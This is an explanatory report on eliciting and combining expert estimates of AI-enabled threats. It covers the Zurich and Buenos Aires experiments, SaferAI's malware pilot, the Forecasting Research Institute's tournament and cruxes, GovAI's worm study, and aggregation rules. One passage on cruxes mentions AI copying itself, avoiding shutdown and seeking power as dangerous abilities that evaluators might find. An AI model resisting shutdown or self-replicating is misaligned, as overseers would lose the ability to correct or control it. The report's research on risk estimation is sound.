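*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) studied what happens when people see others' answers but cannot discuss them. In the experiment, 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12, answered six questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. They answered each question five times and earned money each time they came close to the truth. Between rounds they saw the group's average, everyone's individual answers, or nothing, depending on the question.

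When students saw others' answers, their own converged, but the group's answer did not become significantly more accurate. When 12 estimates were put in order, the truth also lay about one place further from the middle, where it would ideally be. The students nevertheless became more confident. Someone who asked such a group for advice could easily take its close agreement and high confidence as signs of accuracy.

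A mathematical identity that Lorenz and colleagues use explains why convergence can look like progress:

(group average − truth)² = average of (each estimate − truth)² − average of (each estimate − group average)²

The first term on the right is the typical individual error and the second is the diversity of the estimates. Suppose three experts estimate that there are 20, 60 and 100 gangs, and the truth is 50. Their average is 60, so the group's squared error is 100. The average individual squared error is about 1,167 and the diversity is about 1,067. If everybody now moves to 60, the average individual error falls to 100 and the diversity falls to zero, so the group's error is still 100. The experts are more accurate on average, even though the panel has learned nothing. If they all defer to the one who answered 100, the group's error rises to 2,500.

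Experienced professionals also move towards numbers given without reasons. In *Social Influence among Experts*, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues studied reviewers of medical research proposals. According to Marginal Revolution's *Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* (2019), 277 staff at seven American medical schools first scored proposals alone and then saw scores from anonymous "other reviewers", which the researchers had made up. *Prior and Prejudice* (2020) reports that 47% changed their own scores, and that all but one of the roughly 185 changes were towards the invented ones. The reviewers were not foolish to do this, because a real colleague's score would have been some evidence. But the study shows that experts in a panel could move a long way together without any evidence.

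In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) got a much more encouraging result when people could talk. At a public event in Buenos Aires, 5,180 people wrote down answers to eight general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then formed groups of five and tried to agree on answers to four of the questions, with one minute for each. Afterward, everyone answered all eight again alone.

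The average of four groups' agreed answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 people's first answers. Individuals' errors also fell by 31% after discussion. Convergence could explain some of that drop, but the averages of the revised answers improved too, so the groups had gained information. Unlike the tournament and reef studies, this one also measured the effect of answering again without discussion. On the four questions that nobody had discussed, a second attempt reduced the error of the average by less than 3%.

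Agreed answers from one or two groups were no better than the average of the first answers from the same five or ten people. Agreed answers did better only when there were three or more groups. Averages of people's private second answers were generally more accurate than averages of the agreed answers, which supports IDEA's practice of letting people discuss without making them agree.

The most likely reason for the difference from Zurich is that people in Buenos Aires could exchange arguments. When Navajas and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 students, the students rated shared reasoning as the main way they had reached agreement, at 7.7 out of 10. They rated following the most confident speaker between 6 and 7, so confidence also mattered. Other differences may have contributed too. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* describes the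 wider evidence as conflicting, and its title suggests that the distribution of people's first estimates may be part of the explanation.

Strangers estimating the height of a tower also have little reason to fear one another, whereas a junior analyst who contradicts an intelligence chief may face consequences later. None of these experiments put professionals from several fields, with careers at stake, into the same discussion.

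### SaferAI's malware pilot

SaferAI's workshop for *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* came closer to the real task, and the published results include the experts' estimates before and after discussion. In the scenario, a criminal group attacks a large American company by sending carefully targeted emails and then installing malware. The experts estimated the group's probability of success at only one step, creating and deploying the malware.

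SaferAI told the experts that the probability was 25% without a language model, an estimate from professional forecasters in another study. It then showed them five tasks from the Cybench benchmark in order of difficulty. The fastest human team had solved the easiest in seven minutes and the hardest in five and a half hours. The experts gave an estimate for each task, assuming it was the hardest the model could solve, as in SaferAI's later ransomware study.

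Of 20 people invited, 11 accepted and seven took part to the end. SaferAI split them into two groups, separating people from the same organisation and including both the public and private sectors in each group. The online workshop lasted two hours, with 15 minutes for each task. The experts had seven and a half minutes to read about the task and enter an estimate with a short reason in a shared spreadsheet, five minutes to read and discuss each other's answers, and two and a half minutes to give a final estimate.

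SaferAI later excluded responses from two experts who had misunderstood the question. These are the first and final estimates of the five who remained, with SaferAI's numbers for them:

| Fastest human time | Group A, expert 1 | Group A, expert 3 | Group A, expert 4 | Group B, expert 5 | Group B, expert 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 30 → 28% | 35 → 28% | 27 → 28% | 25 → 25.5% | 25.5 → 25.5% |
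| 42 minutes | 55 → 45% | 35 → 35% | 42 → 45% | 27 → 27% | 30 → 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 40 → 40% | 30 → 32% | 50 → 45% | 30 → 30% | 30 → 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 55 → 60% | 40 → 55% | 60 → 60% | 35 → 33% | 32 → 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 65 → 70% | 70 → 70% | 75 → 75% | 37 → 38% | 38 → 38% |

By the last task, the members of each group almost agreed with one another, but the two groups were far apart. Group A argued that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so a model that could solve such hard problems would help them a great deal. Group B argued that benchmark tasks are isolated puzzles, whereas real malware has to handle many connected problems, and that few people know how to use a language model well. Both arguments can be true, since a gang with little skill has the most to gain from a good model and may also be the least able to use it. But each group settled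 on its own argument, and neither heard the other's before giving its final answers.

After discussion, only three of the 25 estimates changed by more than five points, and all three moved towards the rest of the group. The largest change was on the fourth task, where expert 3 went from 40% to 55% after seeing estimates of 55% and 60%.

Expert 3 may have had good reason to change their estimate. Expert 1 had written that the task involved many real-world constraints and was more realistic than the earlier ones, which could have persuaded a colleague. Expert 4 had written that the task "pattern-matches as very impressive" while admitting they didn't understand every stage of it. Changing the estimate because of expert 1's argument would be learning, whereas changing it because two colleagues had given higher numbers would be deferring to a majority, one of whom was unsure. The published table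 gives no reason for the final estimate, and expert 3 may not have known which of these had more influence.

The first estimates do not show whether the experts disagreed independently, because only those for the first task came before any discussion. On that task, the two groups' average first estimates were about five points apart. On the last task, they were 32.5 points apart before the groups discussed it, and discussion widened the gap by only about one point. But an earlier conversation had already shaped expert 5's supposedly private estimate of 37%. Expert 5's reason for it begins "From discussion" and explains that expert 5 now gave more weight to whether a task resembled a real network and less to how hard it was.

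The difference may also have come from who was in each group. With three experts in one group and two in the other, chance could easily have put the more worried ones together, and the groups already differed noticeably on the second task before discussing it. To separate these explanations, SaferAI would have needed to run many more groups or show each group the other's reasons before the final estimates. There is also no correct answer to show which group was closer.

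The baseline probably anchored the experts too. On the second task, an expert who was later excluded answered 25.1%, which makes sense only as a tiny adjustment to 25%. If the forecasters' baseline was wrong, it would have skewed all the answers in the same direction. Some participants also felt inclined to raise their estimate for each new task because they knew the tasks were getting harder.

Discussion probably corrected at least one mistake that a rule against revising answers would have preserved. On the easiest task, the same expert first answered 75%, when nobody else had gone above 35%, and changed this to 30% after talking to the group.

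### Remedies

The evidence for most remedies is indirect. *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (Boudreau, 2026) reviews randomised experiments at journals, conferences and funding agencies, where experts also judge work they cannot easily check. Changes to the process often altered what reviewers did, but it was less clear that they improved reviewers' judgement. Research on how organisations combine separate evaluations into a decision is especially scarce.

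Private first estimates are the best supported precaution, and organisers should collect them for every question before the group discusses any of them. With this procedure, SaferAI's experts could each have given five independent estimates instead of one. They could also have seen the tasks in different orders, which would have shown whether rising difficulty was pushing their answers up. Who will see the first estimates may also matter. In Zurich, the students' first answers seemed to vary less when they knew others would see them, particularly on crime statistics, and Lorenz and colleagues suggest people may have felt uneasy about standing out.

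Some evidence weighs against writing down private answers first. Hertz, Romand-Monnier and colleagues (2016), in *Social influence protects collective decision making from equality bias*, had pairs search for an odd item in a picture. When partners decided separately and then discussed their disagreements, they gave too much weight to the less reliable partner. When they decided together from the start, the more reliable partner led and unequal pairs did better. Perhaps having a written answer made each partner feel entitled to an equal say. But partners in a visual search can soon tell who is better at it, whereas a panel on AI threats may never find out who was right. Private estimates are still safer for such a panel, provided it does not treat every answer as equally well informed.

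Anonymity should reduce deference to rank, but it does little to reduce deference to the group. The students in Zurich converged even though they were anonymous, and scores from anonymous, supposed colleagues still swayed the medical reviewers. Women in the medical experiment changed their scores 13% more often than men, according to *A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other* (2024), and the difference was larger in fields dominated by men. Some people may therefore give way more readily, even to strangers, and their knowledge would then have too little influence on the result.

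Full anonymity removes information that a mixed panel needs. A chemist has good reason to accept a comment about a benchmark only if they know that a machine-learning researcher wrote it. Organisers could label each comment with the writer's field and relevant experience but leave out their name, employer and rank. In a small panel, people may still guess who wrote each comment.

Written reasons let analysts tell an argument from a bare number, but only if people write them. In SaferAI's pilot, expert 7 left the reason blank for all five tasks. Organisers could show the panel everyone's reasons before the numbers, and ask anyone who changes an estimate to name the fact or argument that changed it. Even "three people were higher than me" would be a useful answer, because an analyst could then avoid counting that person as another independent opinion.

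Asking junior members to speak first is easy and should help those who would not contradict a senior colleague. It may make less difference once everyone has written down an opinion. Reviewers at scientific conferences usually write separate reviews before discussing them, and *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions* found no sign that they then followed one another. Speaking order probably matters most in ordinary meetings, where people form their opinions as they listen.

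The evidence is stronger for running several groups in parallel. In Buenos Aires, discussion brought people within a group closer together but moved the groups further apart. Averaging estimates from people in different groups gave 26% less error than averaging the same number from people in the same groups, because members of one group tended to share its mistakes. SaferAI split its experts into small groups partly because discussions among more than five people tend not to make full use of everyone's opinion.

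With only one group, SaferAI would probably have reported either about 70% or about 38% for the hardest task, with little sign that other experts might disagree. Two groups were enough to reveal the disagreement, but more would be needed to show how widely such panels vary. Recruiting them would be difficult, since three groups of five need 15 specialists and SaferAI ended up with seven. If a mixed panel were split into parallel groups, each group would also need someone from every relevant field. Otherwise, one group might have nobody who knows how gangs work.

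Finally, organisers can ask who is expert on which step, so that people defer to the right colleague on each question. A general rating of expertise would not be enough, because colleagues' ratings of the workshop participants were a poor guide to accuracy, and participants' ratings of themselves closely matched those ratings. It is better to ask about specific experience, such as how many ransomware cases someone has investigated or whether they have run the benchmark themselves. Burgman and colleagues recommend testing experts on questions with known answers that resemble the real ones. A threat model would need separate test questions for each step, because a detective who is good at estimating the number of gangs may be bad at judging what a model can do.

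## Disagreements that discussion does not remove

Private estimates and parallel groups can stop a panel from agreeing too easily. But some experts still give very different numbers after they understand one another's reasons. Whether more discussion would help depends on why they disagree.

### Why experts disagree

One panellist might think an employee will believe the voice-cloning gang's call 10% of the time, and another 50%. They may have read the question differently, which a short discussion and clearer wording can fix.

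Experts may also disagree because they have seen different evidence. An investigator who has listened to recordings of real frauds and a researcher who has tested the newest voice software should both adjust their estimates when they share what they know. Sharing works less well if some of the evidence is secret, or if the researcher's knowledge comes from long practice and is hard to put into words.

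Experts who share all their evidence can still have different models of how the world works. In the case of voice-cloning fraud, one expert may believe that employees become suspicious once a fraud has been in the news, while another believes that a familiar voice overrides any warning. Both can usually explain the known cases, so discussion helps them find where they differ but rarely settles who is right. To settle that, they need evidence from situations where their models predict different results, such as a trial in which companies phone their own staff with cloned voices.

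Some disagreements are about values. A panellist may give a high probability because missing a threat seems worse than raising a false alarm. Others agree on the probability but disagree about how much harm is tolerable. Halstead and Righetti note that California's AI law SB 53 uses a threshold of $1 billion in economic harm, while OpenAI tracks abilities that could cause more than $100 billion. Facts about fraud will not resolve that difference. Organisers can at least ask for the probability and the preferred action separately, so that caution doesn't inflate the estimate.

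*Why They Disagree*, an INSEAD working paper on arguments about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts the speakers' premises into similar categories: definitional, factual, causal and moral.

### The 2022 persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave participants unusually good conditions for reaching agreement. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it because it is hard to reach a consensus on how dangerous AI is, as 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* explains. The Institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts how likely AI, nuclear war, pathogens and other threats were to cause a global catastrophe or human extinction.

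The tournament ran from June to October 2022. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams. In the last stage, each team read another team's arguments. The organisers rewarded participants for persuading one another, which gave participants a reason to explain their views well.

The specialists and superforecasters barely converged after months of argument. They disagreed most about AI. The median specialist put the chance that it would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. It is unclear from the results why the discussion had so little effect. Participants may not have listened carefully, or they may have expected different things to happen over the next few years.

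### The search for cruxes

The Institute tested these explanations in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The project brought together 22 people with strongly opposed opinions on whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, and the 11 concerned participants were all domain experts.

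The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an eight-week project on which the median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate of AI risk rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants did not attribute their changes to arguments from the project. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the remaining disagreement.

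The participants also looked for cruxes, which are factual questions whose answers would change the estimates of people who disagree. Many questions that sound relevant are not cruxes. In an example from the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab* page, a forecaster called Eve puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3%. She also thinks there is a 15% chance that a cyberattack will kill or injure at least 100 people before 2030. Such an attack would not change her 3% estimate, so the question does not help to find out whether she should worry more.

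Now suppose another forecaster also starts at 3% but would go up to 10% after such an attack. A consistent forecaster's current estimate has to equal the average of the possible later ones:

risk now = P(attack) × risk if it happens + P(no attack) × risk if it doesn't

The second forecaster's estimate must therefore fall to about 1.8% if there is no attack (0.15 × 10% + 0.85 × 1.8% ≈ 3%). An unlikely event can raise a forecaster's estimate a lot if it happens but will lower it only a little if it doesn't. This is one reason why the answer to a single question rarely closes a large gap between forecasters.

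One of the best cruxes was whether METR, which evaluates AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that learning the answer was expected to close about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap for the median pair of participants. AI's near-term economic effects, though often debated, were not a strong crux.

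The concerned participants' best cruxes were mostly about research on keeping AI under control, while the sceptics' were mostly about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power. Evidence that changed one group's views might therefore not change the other's.

The groups' forecasts were much closer over longer periods. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans in almost all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The median concerned participant put the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including outcomes short of extinction, at 40%, and the median sceptic put it at 30%. But the median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among the concerned participants and 2450 among the sceptics.

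These answers suggest that the groups had different models of the world. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived. The concerned participants also trusted long theoretical arguments more than the sceptics did, although a reader of the Institute's summary suggested that this followed from their position, since anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen.

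The participants were not typical experts. The organisers chose them because they disagreed, and found the concerned ones through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. One highly informative crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Deference may therefore have helped to sustain the disagreement, with each person waiting for trusted colleagues to change their views first.

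Scientists who collaborate with their opponents don't usually switch sides either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave answers the researchers classed as complicated. Some in the last group learned under what conditions each side's theory held, which is useful even if nobody gives up a theory.

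Forecasters may disagree less about narrower threats. In an online discussion, *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty*, the Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive wrote that superforecasters and domain experts had so far been "relatively aligned" on AI-related biological and cyber risks. However, people can agree on an overall risk estimate and still disagree about what makes up that risk.

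### The computer-worm study

Halstead and Righetti, of the research organisation GovAI, studied worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data. The best known are WannaCry and NotPetya, which they estimate caused about $1 billion and $10 billion in damage respectively. Both used EternalBlue, an exploit that the US National Security Agency had developed. Hackers published it in April 2017, North Korea launched WannaCry in May, and Russia launched NotPetya in June. This timing fits the surveyed experts' view that obtaining an exploit is the main obstacle for attackers.

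Halstead and Righetti call an exploit "elite" if it spreads without any action by the victim, gives the attacker at least administrator-level control, and works on more than ten million systems. They wanted to know how much more damage worms would do if AI let many more people write them.

Thirty-three people were invited to a survey run with the Forecasting Research Institute and were paid about $700 each on average. In July and August 2025, 13 superforecasters and eight cybersecurity experts responded. In a second wave in December and January, 13 superforecasters but only four experts did. The respondents all received a 16-page briefing. They never discussed their answers with one another, so discussion might have removed some of their disagreements.

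The respondents considered two scenarios. In the baseline, AI did not improve any further. In the AI scenario, a study found that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write an elite exploit with three months of full-time work. Anyone could download the model, and it had no safeguards. These were the median direct estimates for 2026:

| | Baseline | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
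| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage: experts | about 12% | 41% | 3.5 times |
| The same: superforecasters | about 5% | 15% | 3 times |
| Total yearly damage: experts | $15 billion | $67 billion | about 4.5 times |
| The same: superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion | about 3.3 times |

Risk therefore rose roughly three- to fivefold by either measure. The dollar figures are less convincing, because the historical average since 2009 is about $1 billion a year and Halstead and Righetti consider baseline estimates ten times as high implausible. The relative increase could still be about right if respondents overestimated both scenarios by the same factor, but the survey cannot confirm that.

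The researchers also built a risk model that divides attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most powerful states. For each class, the model multiplies the chance that attackers can launch a worm, the chance that at least one is willing to, and the damage. AI added roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year in expected damage from the first major attack, whether the model used the respondents' median figures or the researchers' own. The medians were usually within a factor of ten of each other.

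### Similar totals from different attackers

The two groups of respondents disagreed sharply within the model. The table below gives their baseline medians for one year, and the last column multiplies the three before it. That product is only a rough guide, because a product of medians can differ from the median of the respondents' individual products.

| Attacker | Group | Willing | Can write the exploit | Can do the rest | Chance of attack |
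|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team of ten experienced hackers | Experts | 60% | 1% | 5% | 0.03% |
| | Superforecasters | 90% | 25% | 50% | 11% |
| Mid-ranking state, such as North Korea | Experts | 57% | 27% | 55% | 8% |
| | Superforecasters | 18% | 70% | 95% | 12% |
| Leading state, such as Russia | Experts | 35% | 94% | 98% | 32% |
| | Superforecasters | 5% | 95% | 99% | 5% |

The chance of at least one attack is about 38% by the experts' estimates and 26% by the superforecasters'. These totals are fairly close, but the experts attribute about four-fifths of the risk to leading states, while the superforecasters attribute most of it to criminal teams and mid-ranking states. Compared with the superforecasters, the experts thought mid-ranking states were about three times as willing to attack but much less able to, and these two disagreements almost cancel out.

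The difference matters for AI policy. Leading states can probably write such exploits already, so AI would add little to the threat from them, but it could add a great deal to the threat from a criminal team. Two panels could therefore report the same baseline but describe threats that need different defences. Halstead and Righetti found that the respondents disagreed even more about the source of the risk in the AI scenario.

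The medians also hide disagreement within each group. Some experts gave mid-ranking states a 1–5% chance of being able to write an elite exploit, and several others gave them more than 50%, so the median of 27% may not match any expert's estimate. Halstead and Righetti's own estimates of ability aren't a fully independent check on the survey, because they adjusted those estimates towards its results where the evidence was ambiguous.

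Part of the split over ability may come from the survey's wording, which asked for the probability that a randomly selected attacker in each class could write the exploit. An expert who answered 1% for teams of ten might have meant that one team in a hundred can do it. With 100 to 1,000 such teams in the world, between one and ten could do it today. The risk model treats all teams as equally able, so the same answer becomes a 1% chance that any of them can. A short discussion could have settled which meaning the expert intended.

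The split over states' willingness looks more like a disagreement between models of the world, because people can know the same facts and still disagree about what North Korea will do next. North Korea has launched one destructive worm, WannaCry, which suggests that it might launch another. But WannaCry brought in only about $250,000 in ransoms, and North Korea has since stolen up to $1.5 billion from a single cryptocurrency exchange, so it may have concluded that targeted theft pays better. Halstead and Righetti put the willingness of mid-ranking states at only 4%.

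### Who could settle each question

The survey recruited its experts for their knowledge of cybersecurity and AI's effects on it. Several of the disputed figures depend on other kinds of knowledge:

| Disputed figure | Who might help | What they might know |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness of states | Intelligence analysts and specialists on North Korea and Russia | How officials judged the 2017 attacks afterwards |
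| Willingness of criminal teams | Police who investigate such teams | Whether fear of arrest has stopped past attacks |
| Ability to write the exploit | Exploit brokers and researchers who analyse attacks | Who has sold or used one |
| Ability to do the rest with AI | Malware analysts and machine-learning researchers | How hackers perform in a controlled trial |
| Damage | Insurers and economists | What the 2017 attacks really cost |

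Police could be especially useful in assessing criminal teams. The respondents gave these teams a 60% or 90% chance of being willing, while the researchers gave them only 4%. The gang that built the Conficker worm, which infected about ten million systems in 2008, never used it for a major attack because the worm had attracted so much attention. An investigator may know whether other gangs drew the same lesson.

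The prices that brokers pay could help show who is able to write an elite exploit. Brokers pay between $1 million and $7 million for one, and Halstead and Righetti argue that prices would collapse if ordinary hackers could write them. Prices are weaker evidence about the best criminal teams, which might keep an exploit for themselves.

The fourth row of the table could matter most in the AI scenario. Both groups thought it very likely that at least one moderately skilled hacker would launch a worm if able to. But the experts' median estimate of the chance that such a hacker could do everything except write the exploit was 0%, compared with 7% for the superforecasters. If AI helped only with the exploit, the experts' estimates would imply no attacks by these hackers. Halstead and Righetti think that an AI good enough to write the exploit would probably help with the rest.

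### The case against averaging

A team that can't settle a disagreement could average the estimates. Keith (1996), in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?*, argued that this is a mistake when the estimates rest on incompatible models.

Suppose one expert believes that North Korea will launch another worm as soon as it can, and puts the chance that it is willing to do so at 60%. Another believes that it now prefers theft, and puts the chance at 5%. The average is 32.5%, which neither theory supports. If the organisers then invite two more people who hold the second theory and also say 5%, the average falls to about 19%, although nobody has learned anything new about North Korea. As Keith points out, the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is correct.

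Averaging inputs can also give a result outside the range of the original answers. For the mid-ranking states, the experts' figures imply an 8% chance of attack and the superforecasters' imply 12%. Averaging the two groups' figures for willingness and for each kind of ability, then multiplying those averages, gives 14%. This calculation combines part of one group's theory with part of the other's.

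The main reply is that somebody still has to decide whether to release the model. Ezra Karger, who helped run the persuasion tournament, points out in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that decision-makers rely on implicit forecasts anyway. A developer that releases the model while refusing to state a number has in effect treated the risk as low enough.

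Cooke (2007), who develops methods for combining expert judgements, observes that people seek such judgements precisely when the science is uncertain, and that experts will then typically disagree. Cooke writes that "the process by which experts come to agree is the scientific method itself". A release decision usually can't wait for experts to reach agreement that way.

An average can also express uncertainty about which theory is right. A decision-maker who thinks the two theories about North Korea are equally likely should bet as if the chance were 32.5%. But the weights then need a better justification than how many people on each side happened to accept an invitation.

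Often the best approach is to work out the decision separately under each threat model. If both lead to the same choice, nobody needs to average them. In the worm study, the median expert and the median superforecaster both thought that safeguards would reduce risk compared with letting anyone download an unprotected model, and that giving trusted defenders a four-month head start would too. A developer choosing only on this risk could therefore reject immediate, unprotected release without deciding which states are willing to attack. But respondents disagreed greatly about how much either policy would help, so their answers are a poor guide to how much a developer should spend on it.

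If the theories lead to different choices, the team can calculate what weight would change the decision. Suppose a developer would hold back an AI model if the chance that North Korea is willing to attack were above 20%. It should then hold the model back if it gives the 60% theory more than about 27% of the weight and the 5% theory the rest (0.27 × 60% + 0.73 × 5% ≈ 20%). People who cannot agree on an exact weight may still agree that it is more than 27%.

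### How to report a split

A report should include every expert's estimate and range, without names if necessary, so that readers can tell a broad spread from two opposing camps. It should also show the results by field. If police and security engineers disagree about gangs, readers may have good reason to trust the police more, but they can't do so if they see only the overall median. If there are only four experts, the report should list their answers instead of using a box plot.

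When experts lack information, a single probability can hide how little they know. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* recommends reporting belief and plausibility. If a die has a star on one side, no star on two sides, and three sides that nobody has seen, the chance of rolling a star is at least one in six (belief) and at most four in six (plausibility). A panel could report the lowest and highest risk that its evidence allows, and say which missing facts account for the gap.

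The report should name the crux as well. For the mid-ranking states in the worm study, a summary might read:

The median estimate of the chance that at least one of these states would be willing to launch a destructive worm within a year was 57% among four cybersecurity experts and 18% among 13 superforecasters. They did not discuss their answers. One possible reason for the gap is that they disagree about whether North Korea regards WannaCry as a failure. Intelligence analysts should review this question before anyone combines the two figures.

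Finally, it should propose a study that could resolve the disagreement. To find out whether hackers can do everything except write the exploit, researchers could give moderately skilled volunteers a harmless stand-in for the exploit on an isolated network and let half of them use AI for the remaining work. Before the trial, each panellist would write down the estimate they would give if most volunteers succeeded and the estimate they would give if almost all failed. If a panellist's two estimates are the same, the trial does not address their crux, and the organisers can redesign the trial before paying for it.

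## Rules for combining estimates into one number

A team that combines its experts' estimates needs an aggregation rule, which turns several estimates into one number or distribution. Different rules can produce very different results from the same estimates.

### Mean, median and odds

The most common rule is the mean:

mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) ÷ n

The median is the middle estimate when the estimates are sorted, or the point halfway between the middle two if there is an even number of estimates.

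The geometric mean of odds takes more work. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 75% chance means odds of 3. The analyst converts every estimate to odds, multiplies them, takes the nth root and converts the result back to a probability:

combined odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/n)

combined probability = combined odds ÷ (1 + combined odds)

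In SaferAI's malware pilot, the final estimates for the hardest task were 70%, 70% and 75% in one discussion group and 38% and 38% in the other. They combine as follows:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean | 58% |
| Median | 70% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 59% |
| Mean of the two groups' means | 55% |

SaferAI used the mean in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. The median is a poor choice for a panel split into two camps, because it depends on which camp has more members. If one of the experts who answered 70% had given the other group's answer, the median would have dropped from 70% to 38%, and the mean only from 58% to 52%.

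### Rare events and limits

The choice of rule matters more for rare events. Suppose three experts put the yearly chance of an AI-assisted epidemic at 0.005%, 0.3% and 1%. The mean is about 0.44%, the median is 0.3% and the geometric mean of odds is about 0.11%. If a regulator's limit were 0.2%, the mean and the median would exceed it but the geometric mean would not. If the limit were 0.4%, only the mean would exceed it.

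The mean of small probabilities depends mostly on the highest estimate. If the most worried expert said 10% instead of 1%, the mean would rise to 3.4%, but the geometric mean to only about 0.26%. The geometric mean is more sensitive to very low answers. If the least worried expert said 0.0005% instead of 0.005%, the geometric mean would fall by half and the mean would hardly change. A single answer of 0% makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other answers are. This is a practical problem because people sometimes write 0% when they mean "very unlikely".

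Each rule has a good argument for it. If one of the three experts is right and nobody knows which, the chance of an epidemic is the mean of their estimates. With the geometric mean, the team gets the same answer whether it updates on new evidence before or after combining the estimates. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, note that advocates of the geometric mean call it "externally Bayesian" for this reason. Suppose two experts say 10% and 90%, and then a new finding doubles the odds. Both rules combine the original estimates to 50%, and doubling those odds gives 67%. If the experts update first, to 18% and 95%, the geometric mean is still 67% but the mean is 56%.

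For a limit on severe harm, the mean is the more cautious rule, since it is never lower than the geometric mean when all the estimates are below 50%. But one alarmed expert can push the mean over the limit. A team should commit to a rule before it sees any estimates. Otherwise a developer or a critic could pick whichever rule puts the model on the side of the limit they prefer.

### Combining ranges

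Experts usually estimate a quantity by giving a range. Averaging the ends of their ranges, the obvious way to combine them, can produce a range that every expert considers very unlikely. If one expert is 90% sure that there are between 10 and 20 gangs, and another is 90% sure that there are between 80 and 100, averaging gives a range of 45 to 60, which each expert thinks has at most a 10% chance of being right.

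A mixture of distributions avoids this. The analyst turns each expert's answers into a full probability distribution and then averages the probabilities for every possible value:

P(at most x gangs) = w₁ × P₁(at most x gangs) + … + wₙ × Pₙ(at most x gangs)

The weights w add up to 1, so each is 1/n if all n experts count equally. For the two experts above, the mixture has a 90% range from slightly over 10 to slightly under 100, with very little probability in the middle. For the probability of a single event, an equally weighted mixture is the mean of the experts' probabilities.

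Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, used questions with known answers to compare averaging experts' medians with taking the median of the mixture of their distributions. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the median of the mixture was close to 200. Across 49 studies, averaging the medians typically gave an error about 1.46 times as large as taking the median of the mixture.

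Groups that use the IDEA protocol normally average the ends of their ranges. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020), in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, reanalysed the Great Barrier Reef predictions, combining them in several ways. In a typical group, the averaged 90% ranges contained the truth 77% of the time, and the mixture's ranges did so 85% of the time. The mixture's ranges were also wider, covering about 42% of the full spread of answers, compared with 25% for averaging. For a threat model, the extra width is probably worth accepting, because an overconfident range leaves out the worst outcomes.

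### Combining before or after multiplying

A threat model multiplies its factors, so the analyst also has to decide whether to combine the experts' estimates before or after multiplying. Suppose one expert thinks there are 100 gangs with a 1% chance of success each, and another thinks there are 10 gangs with a 10% chance each. If every gang makes one attempt, both experts expect one successful attack. But averaging each factor first gives 55 gangs with a 5.5% chance each, or about three successful attacks.

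Murray and colleagues avoided this in their cyberattack models by running the simulation separately for each expert, using that expert's figures for every factor, and then pooling the results in a mixture. This works only if every expert estimates every factor. If police estimate the number of gangs and security engineers estimate the success rate, the analyst has to combine the estimates for each factor before multiplying.

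Both professions must then have the same gangs in mind. In the example, a panel that combined the first expert's count with the second expert's success rate would expect ten successful attacks, although neither expert expects more than one.

### Cooke's classical model

All these rules can give all experts equal weight. Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions. These are questions from the experts' own field whose answers the analyst knows, or will soon know, but the experts don't.

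For each seed question, the experts give a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. Suppose the question is how many voice-cloning frauds a bank recorded last quarter, and a detective answers 40, 90 and 200. The detective thinks there is a 5% chance that the number is below 40, a 45% chance that it is between 40 and 90, a 45% chance that it is between 90 and 200, and a 5% chance that it is above 200. If the bank recorded 120 frauds, the true number falls in the third of these four bins.

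After ten seed questions, the analyst counts how many of the true values fell in each bin. Here are invented results for the detective and an engineer:

| Where the truth fell | Expected | Detective | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5th percentile | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Between the 5th and 50th | 4.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Between the 50th and 95th | 4.5 | 5 | 3 |
| Above the 95th percentile | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
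| Calibration score | | 0.68 | 0.10 |

To get the calibration score, the analyst first measures the gap between the actual and expected shares:

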